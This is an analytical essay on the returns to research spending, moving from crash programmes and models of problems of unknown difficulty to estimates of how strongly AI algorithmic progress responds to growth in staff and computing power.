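Advocates of a crash programme usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. People choose these examples because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often such programmes succeed.

Crash programmes can look more successful than they are if people forget the failures. In an invented example, governments start 20 crash programmes. Eight of the ten whose basic science is settled succeed, but only one of the ten whose basic science is unsettled does, which makes nine successes and 11 failures. If people remember every success but only a quarter of the failures, crash programmes will appear to succeed about 77% of the time. The true figure is 45% overall, and 10% for programmes whose basic science is unsettled.

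Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying and failing to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Engineers ran reactors and jet engines on the ground, but could not make the shielding light enough for a practical plane. President Kennedy cancelled the programme two months before he proposed the moon landing. The two programmes shared a president, a treasury and many contractors, so a lack of money or determination is unlikely to explain why only the aircraft failed.

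The vaccines for AIDS and Covid-19 allow a closer comparison. In 1997 President Clinton called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years and compared the goal to Kennedy's goal of a moon landing. Governments and foundations have since spent billions of dollars on the search, and several vaccines have failed in large trials. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's cells, and almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy. Most people recover from Covid-19, so vaccine developers knew from the beginning that the immune system could defeat that virus.

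A few cases cannot prove that money speeds research up more when the science is settled, especially since it is easy to decide afterwards that the science was settled. In 1942 the atomic bomb's designers were not certain of success, and they paid for several routes because they expected some to fail. But they knew what material they had to make and could measure how much they had, so they had a way to tell whether to spend the next dollar on a separation plant, a reactor or the bomb itself.

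## How much does extra money help when nobody knows how hard the problem is?

A government funding fusion power research may not know whether success will cost $1 billion or $100 billion. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that in this situation the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total spending, so each doubling of the total adds about the same number of percentage points.

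### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Spending D solves the problem, and spending any less achieves nothing. Returns diminish because the funder doesn't know D. If the funder knew that D was $5 billion, every dollar up to that point would be equally necessary, and returns would not diminish. When D is unknown, an extra $1 billion makes the difference only if D falls within that $1 billion. A funder unsure of D's order of magnitude should think it much more likely to fall between $1 billion and $2 billion than between $50 billion and $51 billion.

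He has in mind problems for which no tenfold range of difficulty, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, has more than about a 30% chance of containing D. On a logarithmic scale, a funder's beliefs would then form a broad, smooth curve. He approximates it with a flat line between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is:

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

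If x is $100 million and y is $100 billion, the range covers almost exactly ten doublings, so each one adds 10 percentage points. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion is a full doubling, but adding the same $1 billion to $10 billion is only about a seventh of a doubling, so it adds 1.4 points.

These figures are the chances before anyone has spent anything. A funder who arrives after $10 billion of failed work knows that D is more than $10 billion, which rules out two thirds of the range on a logarithmic scale. The next $1 billion then has a 4% chance of success (1.4% divided by 33.3%).

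| Spent so far | Chance of success by then | Points added by the next $1 billion | Chance that the next $1 billion succeeds if the problem is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 10.0 | 15% |
| $10 billion | 67% | 1.4 | 4% |
| $50 billion | 90% | 0.3 | 3% |
| $90 billion | 98% | 0.2 | 10% |

The rise at the end of the last column comes from assuming that $100 billion will certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. After z dollars without success, the next dollar has a chance α/z of succeeding, where α is a constant. That chance falls as z grows, but each further doubling of the total is as likely to succeed as the one before.

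Some problems turn out to be impossible, and neither version accounts for that. If the funder in the example initially thought there was a 50% chance that no solution exists, spending $10 billion without success should raise that to 75%. The next $1 billion would then have a 1% chance of success instead of 4%.

### Neglected problems and early spending

In the example, the next dollar is five times as likely to solve the problem after $1 billion of failed work as after $10 billion. This is an argument for funding neglected problems. Cotton-Barratt writes the value of an extra dollar as:

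kB/z

B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and z is total spending so far. k equals p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y. B, z and k correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability, which GiveWell, which advises donors, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people choosing careers, already used to compare causes.

A bad guess about y does limited harm because y appears only inside a logarithm. Raising the hardest plausible case from $100 billion to $1 trillion would reduce the chance of success between $10 billion and $11 billion from 4% to 2%. A bad guess about p can do much more harm. Experts may neglect a problem because they have good reason to think it hopeless, and in that case low spending is not a reason to fund it.

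The formula also gives a reason to spend early. Spending a dollar now instead of next year might bring the solution a year sooner, at the loss of a year's interest. A funder acting alone should therefore keep spending until kB/z falls to the interest rate. With 3% interest and a k of 1/15, total spending should reach about 2.2 times the solution's yearly benefit. Taken literally, the formula would justify spending about $22 billion immediately on a solution worth $10 billion a year. But Cotton-Barratt assumes that research can move freely from one year to another, and spending that much at once would raise salaries in the field and lead to more duplicated work.

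The calculation changes if other funders are also spending and don't react to the extra money. An extra dollar then brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the field's annual spending in dollars when the solution arrives. An extra $100 million saves about five weeks if the field is spending $1 billion a year by then, but less than four days if it is spending $10 billion. So the benefit of extra money depends on how big the field will be later, as well as how big it is today.

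Cotton-Barratt applies a simplified version to fusion. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. This gives an expected benefit of $22 for every dollar. He offers it as a rough estimate that might justify a more careful one. Assuming a ten-thousandfold increase instead would only halve the answer, whereas an error in the $1 trillion figure would change the answer by the same proportion.

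Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, also favours early work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He expects more people to work on them later, and some of the risks could arrive before then.

### From one problem to a whole field

A field contains many problems, and researchers usually have some idea which ones are easier. Imagine ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest pay $10 million for the first ten solutions, $100 million for the next ten and $1 billion for the last ten. If the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt calls this the "law of logarithmic returns". Returns diminish here because the remaining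 problems are harder, rather than because the funder is uncertain.

Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. He modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers dividing their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, close to the fifth that a logarithm predicts. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the predicted 2, because few problems remained and each received more effort.

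If returns are logarithmic and a field's resources grow exponentially, its output rises by the same amount each year. Cotton-Barratt gives a medical example in which research spending grows 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises six months per decade. Each doubling of total resources would then add about 14 months, whatever the starting point. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries accumulated steadily while resources grew exponentially, and inferred a logarithmic law.

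Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people in a field with the number who made first-rate contributions. The law fitted except in the early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. Under a square-root law, quadrupling the number of people doubles the number of first-rate contributors, however large the field already is. In a large field, this is a much better return than a logarithmic law gives. The relationship also fluctuated a good deal, so neither law would predict a particular decade well.

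### Searching for the best of many ideas

In many fields, researchers look for the best design they can find rather than a single correct answer. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models this search as repeated draws from a fixed distribution of possible techniques, where a draw is useful only if it beats the best so far. Kortum wanted to explain why US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

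After K draws, the next one has a chance of about 1/K of being the best yet. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that this holds for almost any distribution. Jones compares the draws to daily temperatures, where the chance of a new record is one divided by the number of days so far. Adding up these chances gives about 5 improvements in the first 100 draws, 10 in the first 10,000 and 14 in the first million. The number of improvements therefore rises with the logarithm of effort, as in Cotton-Barratt's model.

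The size of the improvements depends on how common exceptional ideas are. The table shows the level that only one draw in K exceeds, which is a good guide to the best of K draws. The columns use different units, so only the growth within each column is comparable.

| Number of draws (K) | Normal distribution | Exponential distribution | Pareto distribution with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10 |
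| 10,000 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

If results follow a normal distribution, exceptional ones are so rare that making ten thousand times as many attempts only about doubles the best result. The best result grows with the square root of the logarithm of K, the number of attempts. In an exponential distribution, it grows with the logarithm of K. In a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, extremely good results are much less rare, and the best result grows as K^(1/a), where a is the distribution's exponent. A funder has much more reason to pay for a very large search if the tail is heavy.

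With a Pareto distribution and no duplicated work, the search model becomes the Jones model with λ equal to 1 and β equal to a. The earlier estimate of β for the US economy was about 3, so doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by 26%. The estimate for chips was 0.19, which, taken literally, would mean that nearly two thirds of all improvements made chips at least ten times as dense. Chip makers advanced in much smaller steps, so a search through one unchanging set of designs is a poor model of their industry.

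Kortum showed in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), that steady exponential growth in his model requires a Pareto distribution. Jones found another way to get such growth by treating ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. Ten ingredients make 1,024 combinations and 20 make more than a million. Most may be worthless, a concern the economist George Akerlof reportedly raised when Paul Romer presented similar calculations. But if the values of the combinations follow an exponential distribution and researchers can evaluate them all, doubling the number of ingredients doubles the value of the best combination.

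That condition is hard to meet, because going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds another million recipes, and a laboratory that had to test each one separately would gain little from its extra money. Jones cites rising numbers of patents and papers as evidence for his model over Kortum's, which predicts a constant flow of valuable ideas. Kortum had counted only domestic patents, which showed little trend, and neither count measures how good the ideas were.

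### When the logarithmic rule fails

Sometimes people know part of the cost. Suppose the problem in the first example also requires a machine that costs $5 billion. The second billion dollars then adds nothing to the chance of success. The sixth, which is the first to pay for research with the machine, adds 33 percentage points, and the eleventh adds 2.6. Returns increase up to the price of the machine and diminish afterwards, so a funder who can't afford it should probably choose another problem. The planners of the 1976 fusion programme similarly warned that a flat budget might never produce a reactor.

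A known but slow method has the opposite effect. If a brute-force search would certainly solve the problem for $10 billion, the chance of success jumps to 100% once spending reaches that amount. Research on quicker methods still has roughly logarithmic returns at lower levels of spending.

A field might also need a minimum number of people. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) compared the yearly numbers of papers and new authors in six young fields. The table uses their exponents to show how much the number of papers rose when the number of new authors doubled.

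| Field | Rise in papers |
|---|---|
| Prions, the proteins behind "mad cow disease" | 72% |
| H5N1 bird flu | 83% |
| Cosmic strings | 119% |
| Cosmological inflation | 143% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 150% |
| Quantum computing, above about 1,000 new authors a year | 158% |

In quantum computing, the number of papers only kept pace with the number of new authors until the field reached that size. The change came around 1994 and 1995, when researchers discovered important quantum algorithms and ways to test them. Those discoveries probably attracted the newcomers and gave everyone more to write about, so the change may not mean that a field needs a minimum size before returns increase. The measure can also exaggerate increasing returns, because authors who joined in earlier years keep publishing but don't count as newcomers.

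The apparent gains from size are much smaller when researchers count all the authors in a field. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared subfields of physics, mathematics and economics. Subfields with twice as many authors had 101% to 111% more papers. When each author was counted once for every paper they appeared on, the difference fell to 84% to 95%, because larger subfields had more authors per paper. Neither study measured the papers' quality.

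*Are there scale economies in scientific production?* reports survey evidence from Germany on research groups rather than whole fields. In three scientific fields, groups had increasing returns over some ranges of size and at least constant returns at other sizes. A funder might therefore get more from enlarging a few very small groups than from founding new ones of the same size.

Early work can also make later work easier. Kortum left this out of his 1994 model to keep it simple, but suggested that successful research might improve the distribution that later researchers draw from. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* points out that very strong spillovers across the economy would not fit the long decline in patents per researcher. A single young field could still be an exception.

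In the first example, after $1 billion of failed work, spending another $2 billion directly on the problem has a 24% chance of success. If the funder instead spends $1 billion on tools that make later research ten times as productive, the other $1 billion buys as much research as $10 billion would have without them, and the chance rises to 52%. The tools are the better choice only if they more than double productivity, and a funder may not know in advance whether they will.

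Failure is also hard to interpret, because the problem may be harder than expected or the approach may be wrong. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. Thinking up the approaches also takes effort. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. An approach that failed after a little effort may be worth trying again once several others have failed, because those failures make it more likely that the problem is hard.

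## How strong are the returns to research effort in AI?

Most estimates put the return to research (λ/β) in AI near 1. In a field that grows steadily, this means algorithmic efficiency doubles about once each time research effort doubles. But AI companies publish little about how much research they do or how much computing power their newest models needed, and reasonable choices of data can move the estimate from about 0.4 to more than 2.

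### Growth in research effort

Staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, according to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Combining the two requires knowing what share of research spending goes to each. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose, then, that a third of spending goes to staff growing 2.5-fold a year and two thirds to computing power growing 3.3-fold. Research effort grows at a continuous yearly rate of:

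(1/3) ln 2.5 + (2/3) ln 3.3 = 1.10

Research effort has grown almost exactly threefold a year. The split of spending between salaries and chips hardly affects this figure, because staff and chips have grown at similar rates. If salaries made up 80% of spending, effort would still grow 2.6-fold a year.

Whom to count matters much more. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grows by only about 23% a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the same problem for chess software, where effort could mean the people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. Staff at the leading laboratories is probably the better measure for the most advanced AI models, but those laboratories also use outside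 ideas, and some of their new staff were already doing AI research elsewhere.

The available figures also leave out some inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on training data, or on running AI systems that help with research. The second input is growing quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running such models made up 5% of a laboratory's research spending and grew a hundredfold in a year, research effort would grow about 3.6-fold instead of threefold. Leaving out a fast-growing input makes the return look higher than it is. Using total headcount can make it look lower than it is if sales staff, who do no research, are the fastest-growing group.

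### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows figures that Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collected. The intervals are 95%, except the one for the cost of running models, which is 90%.

| What researchers measured | Yearly gain in efficiency | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models at small scale | 1.5-fold | – |
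| Pretraining of language models at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | – |
| Training of image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Pretraining of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| All methods together (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| All methods together (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | – |

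Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Estimates limited to this stage leave out later improvements, such as further training on examples of good answers, or software that lets a model use tools. Forethought's report on automated AI research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an analysis in which one such improvement often helped as much in a particular domain as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it about a hundredfold. These gains may not carry over to other tasks, so multiplying them would exaggerate overall progress. But they make it plausible that the whole system has improved faster than pretraining alone.

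Progress looks much faster when measured by prices, though research is only one reason they fall. Tadepalli cites yearly declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold in the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. Some of that comes from better chips and some from changes in what companies charge. A company can also spend more on training a model to make it cheaper to run, which shifts the cost from running to training. The 3.2-fold figure in the table excludes improvements in hardware.

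### The effect of scale

The difference between small and large training runs is harder to interpret. Suppose a new method saves nothing in a small run but cuts the computing power needed for a very large one by 90%. A lab with many chips would measure a tenfold efficiency gain, while a lab with few chips would measure none. If the lab with few chips then bought more, its measured efficiency would rise without any new ideas.

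This seems to have happened to a large extent. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study supplied the first two rows of the table, retrained old types of model with and without individual innovations. Tadepalli reports that the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed 2,700-fold. The remaining gain, which would have helped at any scale, was only 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year.

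Some of the progress usually credited to researchers therefore depended on companies building larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this equation:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better methods increase a model's capability (C) only while algorithmic efficiency (A) is smaller than training compute (T). If a company stopped enlarging its training runs, its researchers could keep improving A, but C would stop rising once A reached T.

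They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have concentrated on methods for large training runs because they knew that larger runs were coming. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found methods that work well at a fixed scale. Past data can't show how many such methods exist, because computing power kept growing.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

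Efficiency estimates measure how few resources developers need to match an old result. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of model capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later Epoch analysis with data up to September 2026 puts it at about 14.

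The formula for the return uses percentage growth in efficiency, so a gain in index points must be converted first. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a comparison of models that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. A rise of 14 to 15 points a year is therefore equivalent to growing training compute roughly nine- to tenfold a year with unchanged methods. Actual training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it is still growing 4.5-fold, better methods must account for the remaining factor of about two a year.

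That figure may be too low. The newer models in such a comparison tend to have better methods as well as more training compute, so the comparison may attribute too much of their improvement to compute. Tadepalli cites another analysis, which attributes slightly more than half of the growth in a similar index to software. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, this would imply an efficiency gain of about fivefold a year. The index is therefore compatible with annual gains of twofold to fivefold, and too little is known about the training compute of models released since 2024 to narrow the range.

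### From growth rates to a return

When growth is steady, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The table applies this to several efficiency estimates. One column uses the threefold growth in effort calculated above, and the other uses the growth in staff alone, which is 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return, counting staff and computing power | Return, counting staff only |
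|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate a return of about 1, assuming that efficiency, staff and chips all triple each year. They call their calibration very rough.

A return of 1 is compatible with a very rapid fall in research productivity. If research effort and AI efficiency both triple every year, each unit of effort contributes a third as much to the growth rate as it did the year before. Research productivity then halves about every seven and a half months, compared with every ten years for computer chips. Part of this gap arises because AI efficiency would be growing about three times as fast as chip density did. The rest comes from AI's lower return, since research productivity would halve with each doubling of AI efficiency, but halved only once for about every five doublings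 of chip density.

The calculation works only if effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily for some time, which is doubtful. Suppose the true return is 1 and effort has long grown 1.5-fold a year, then suddenly starts tripling every year. Efficiency will at first keep growing 1.5-fold a year, so dividing the two growth rates gives 0.37. After two years, the measured return rises to 0.84 if λ and β are both 1, but only to 0.64 if both are 0.5. A recent hiring boom can therefore make research look less productive than it is.

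The staff figures come mostly from the boom after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while the standard estimate for pretraining covers 2012 to 2023. If effort only doubled each year during that earlier period, a 2.7-fold annual efficiency gain would imply a return of 1.4. Including the missing inputs could lower the estimate again. It isn't clear which error is larger, so a figure of 1.0 shouldn't be read as precise to the first decimal place.

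### Published estimates

Several researchers have estimated the returns to research effort for particular kinds of software. Tadepalli compares his result with theirs, including those in Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Study | Field | Central estimate | Range |
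|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI performance on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | Several | – | 1 to 4 |

The lowest central estimate corresponds to a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency per doubling of effort, and the highest to a 3.7-fold gain. Most of the estimates' ranges include 1. The studies share some data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

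Chess is useful because researchers can measure progress directly. Erdil and colleagues studied versions of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024 and measured how much less computing power newer versions needed to play as well as older ones. Most updates brought small gains, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. Such a jump can distort estimates that assume smooth progress, so Erdil and colleagues built statistical models in which progress is partly random and sometimes sudden. Tadepalli converted the standard error they reported into the range for chess in the table.

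Their main warning, which applies to every estimate in the table, is that data on research effort often fails to improve a model's predictions significantly over those of a model in which effort has no effect. This can happen even if research matters, because effort usually rises smoothly over time, so either effort or the passage of time can explain the same progress. They also found that the estimates of λ, β and the return changed substantially under different assumptions about randomness, and theory gives little help in choosing between those assumptions.

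Tadepalli's estimate of the return, 1.07, depends partly on his judgement about how to weight four measures of efficiency. He gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models and a sixth each to pretraining, image classification and the 9% yearly gain that doesn't depend on scale. He divides the result by growth in staff of about 2.4-fold a year. Leaving out the scale-independent measure would raise the return to about 1.26, and using it alone would give about 0.1. The width of his interval comes mostly from uncertainty about efficiency. Even if he knew the growth in staff exactly, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.3.

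The image-classification measure comes from an earlier study by Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated in 2022 that the computing power needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. If effort grows at a constant rate, a halving time of 4 months would imply a return more than six times as high as one of 25 months, so the wide ranges in the estimates for computer vision are not surprising.

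Forethought looked at more fields and found large differences between them. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency doubled every 4 to 6 months for language translation, every 4 months for the game Go, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The translation and game studies covered shorter periods and were less thorough. Among algorithms in general, nearly half of the types studied had hardly improved on large problems over several decades.

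For language models, Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. It considered the eight-month estimate for training too slow because that estimate omits improvements after pretraining, and the estimate of roughly four months for running costs too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Six months is a sensible compromise rather than a measurement. With effort growing threefold a year, it would imply a return of about 1.3.

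A fast doubling time alone is also weak evidence of a high return. Efficiency in Dota may have improved so quickly because a laboratory had just begun to put serious effort into it. To estimate the return, we would need to know how fast that effort was growing over the same short period.

### A longer record

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to avoid the problem of short records by following AI over several decades. They used this equation:

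Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is a measure of output, such as papers or patents per year, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A is everything else that affects productivity. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to computing power. It is set at 0.20 because staff pay made up about 80% of the value added by US research organisations.

Computing power doubled about every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten. This difference would be explained if the elasticity of research output with respect to computing power were 0.20. Doubling computing power would then raise output by only about 15%, so output would take five doublings, or about ten years, to double. In this account, AI research grew much more slowly than computing power because it depended mainly on people, whose numbers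 also grew more slowly.

The fit is good but doesn't prove that explanation, because almost any two quantities that grow steadily over decades will fit each other well. The model accounted for 93% of the variation in patents and 88% in papers, but only 66% to 79% in the performance measures, some of which had as few as nine observations. The performance measures also doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did. One is an index of 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, which rises when researchers introduce new tests as well as when they do better on old ones.

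Douglas and Verstyuk also assumed that AI research used a constant share of all US computing power, but they point out evidence against this. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was equivalent to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing power rose this quickly, its research inputs grew faster than in their model, which would help explain the faster recent progress.

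The study's equation has no term for rising difficulty, so it gives no value for λ/β. The elasticity of 0.20 is also a poor guide to today's leading laboratories, which seem to spend most of their research budgets on computing power. The study is more useful as a reminder that counting papers can give a very different picture of progress from measuring performance.

### What a return near 1 means for hiring

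Even with a return near 1, doubling a laboratory's staff might not double its speed. The effect depends on λ, which can't be determined from growth rates, so a return of 1 could mean that λ and β are both 1 or that both are 0.25. Erdil and colleagues cite a combined analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs, which is a reason to expect λ to be well below 1.

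The table shows how much more efficient a laboratory's methods become than under its original plan if it permanently doubles all the research inputs in that plan. It assumes a return of 1, effort that triples every year, and a laboratory that relies only on its own discoveries.

| λ and β | After one year | After three years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 67% | 96% | 100% |
| Both 0.5 | 38% | 78% | 100% |
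| Both 0.25 | 20% | 50% | 100% |

The return determines the last column. At a return of 0.4, the methods would eventually be 1.3 times as efficient as under the old plan, and at 2.1 they would be 4.3 times as efficient. But the lead in time approaches the doubling time of effort in every case, about seven and a half months.

Staff is only one input to a laboratory's research effort. Doubling the staff without buying more computing power raises effort by 26% if the elasticity of effort with respect to staff is one third and stays the same over such a large change. With a λ of 0.5, research would go 12% faster at first, and the lead would eventually approach two and a half months.

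A return near 1 also means that a laboratory can't maintain its rate of progress if its effort stops growing. Suppose efficiency has been tripling each year and the laboratory freezes both staff and computing power. If λ and β are both 1, efficiency grows 2.1-fold in the first year after the freeze, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. If both are 0.25, progress slows more gradually, with efficiency growing 2.6-fold, 2.2-fold and 1.9-fold over the same three years.

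Chan and colleagues treat a return of 1 as a threshold because they are asking whether fully automated AI research would keep accelerating. Better algorithms don't create more human researchers, so returns of 0.9 and 1.1 have similar consequences for a laboratory that depends on people. Doubling its research effort would eventually make its methods 1.9 times as efficient with a return of 0.9, and 2.1 times as efficient with a return of 1.1.

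All of these figures are based on the assumption that the methods researchers discover will be useful at the scale the laboratory can afford. Past gains depended heavily on larger training runs, so a laboratory that hires more people but can't enlarge its runs may gain much less.

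## Does AI research lack researchers or computing power?

The estimate that doubling a laboratory's staff alone raises its research effort by 26% holds only if staff keep their one-third share of that effort as their numbers grow, which they may not. Researchers can replace some computing power if they can find good methods with fewer experiments, but if every idea needs a large experiment, most of the new staff will have to wait for chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The value of σ has little effect on the estimate when a laboratory doubles its staff, but a large effect when it increases its staff tenfold. Estimates of σ for AI range from about zero to more than 2.5.

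### How far people can replace computing power

When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its computing power per researcher by σ%. The same number determines what happens when one input grows and the other doesn't. Let L and K be staff and computing power as multiples of their present amounts, and let s be the share of effort that staff account for today. Research effort is then:

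R = [s L^ρ + (1 − s) K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes L^s K^(1−s). The table uses s = 1/3 and shows research effort as a multiple of its present level.

| Change | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the staff | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Ten times the staff | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| A hundred times the staff | 20 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Twice the computing power | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
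| Ten times the computing power | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

At σ = 0.5, adding researchers alone cannot raise research effort above 1.5 times its present level, and adding computing power alone cannot more than triple it, because the input in short supply comes to determine almost all of the result. After a tenfold increase in staff, hiring another 1% would add only 0.05% to effort at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.67% at σ = 2.58.

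Duplicated work reduces the gain from extra staff further. With a λ of 0.5, ten times the staff would make research 1.8 times as fast at σ = 2.58, 1.5 times as fast at σ = 1, and 1.2 times as fast at σ = 0.5.

Doubling a laboratory's staff would increase its spending by a third if wages stayed the same. Unless σ is close to zero, this would raise effort by 20% to 30%, compared with 33% if the laboratory spent the same money on a third more of everything. The choice between staff and chips therefore makes a fairly small difference for an increase of this size.

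### Evidence from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one firm in one year, and 11 are from DeepMind.

Their method relies on the response to prices. If firms minimize their costs, then:

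ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of renting a given amount of computation. Each firm has its own constant. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the firms bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make people and computing power good substitutes.

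Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because larger models may need larger experiments. They replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a firm could run near the scale of its largest models. A firm whose research compute equals the compute of its main training run can run one full-scale experiment. If results from runs a thousandth of that size carry over reliably, it can run a thousand. With this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra staff add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

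Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and has an upper limit of about 0.7 for the second.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same and the price of computing halves. A laboratory doubles its staff, makes its training runs ten times as large, and buys ten times as much research compute.

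Research compute per employee has risen fivefold, while labour has become twice as expensive relative to computing. That gives a σ of ln 5/ln 2, or 2.3. But a full-scale experiment now uses ten times the computing power at half the price, so it costs five times as much. The laboratory can run the same number as before, shared among twice as many people. Experiments per employee have therefore halved while their relative cost has risen fivefold, which gives a σ of ln 2/ln 5, or 0.43. Experiments per employee have fallen proportionally much less than their price has risen, as one would expect if staff could not easily do without them.

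Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The data are better for the version that uses raw computing power. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should leave σ unchanged. Instead, σ falls to about zero.

That test is weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one third of training compute. Training compute is therefore part of the quantity they were trying to explain, and adding it to the other side of the equation would change the estimate of σ even if raw computing power were the right measure. Adding training compute also makes the second version explain 98% of the variation in the data, so the close fit is no sign that this version is true.

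Under the same assumption, every firm could run the same number of full-scale experiments every year, unless firms got better at learning from small ones. The second estimate of σ then depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices, after adjusting for the growth of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.
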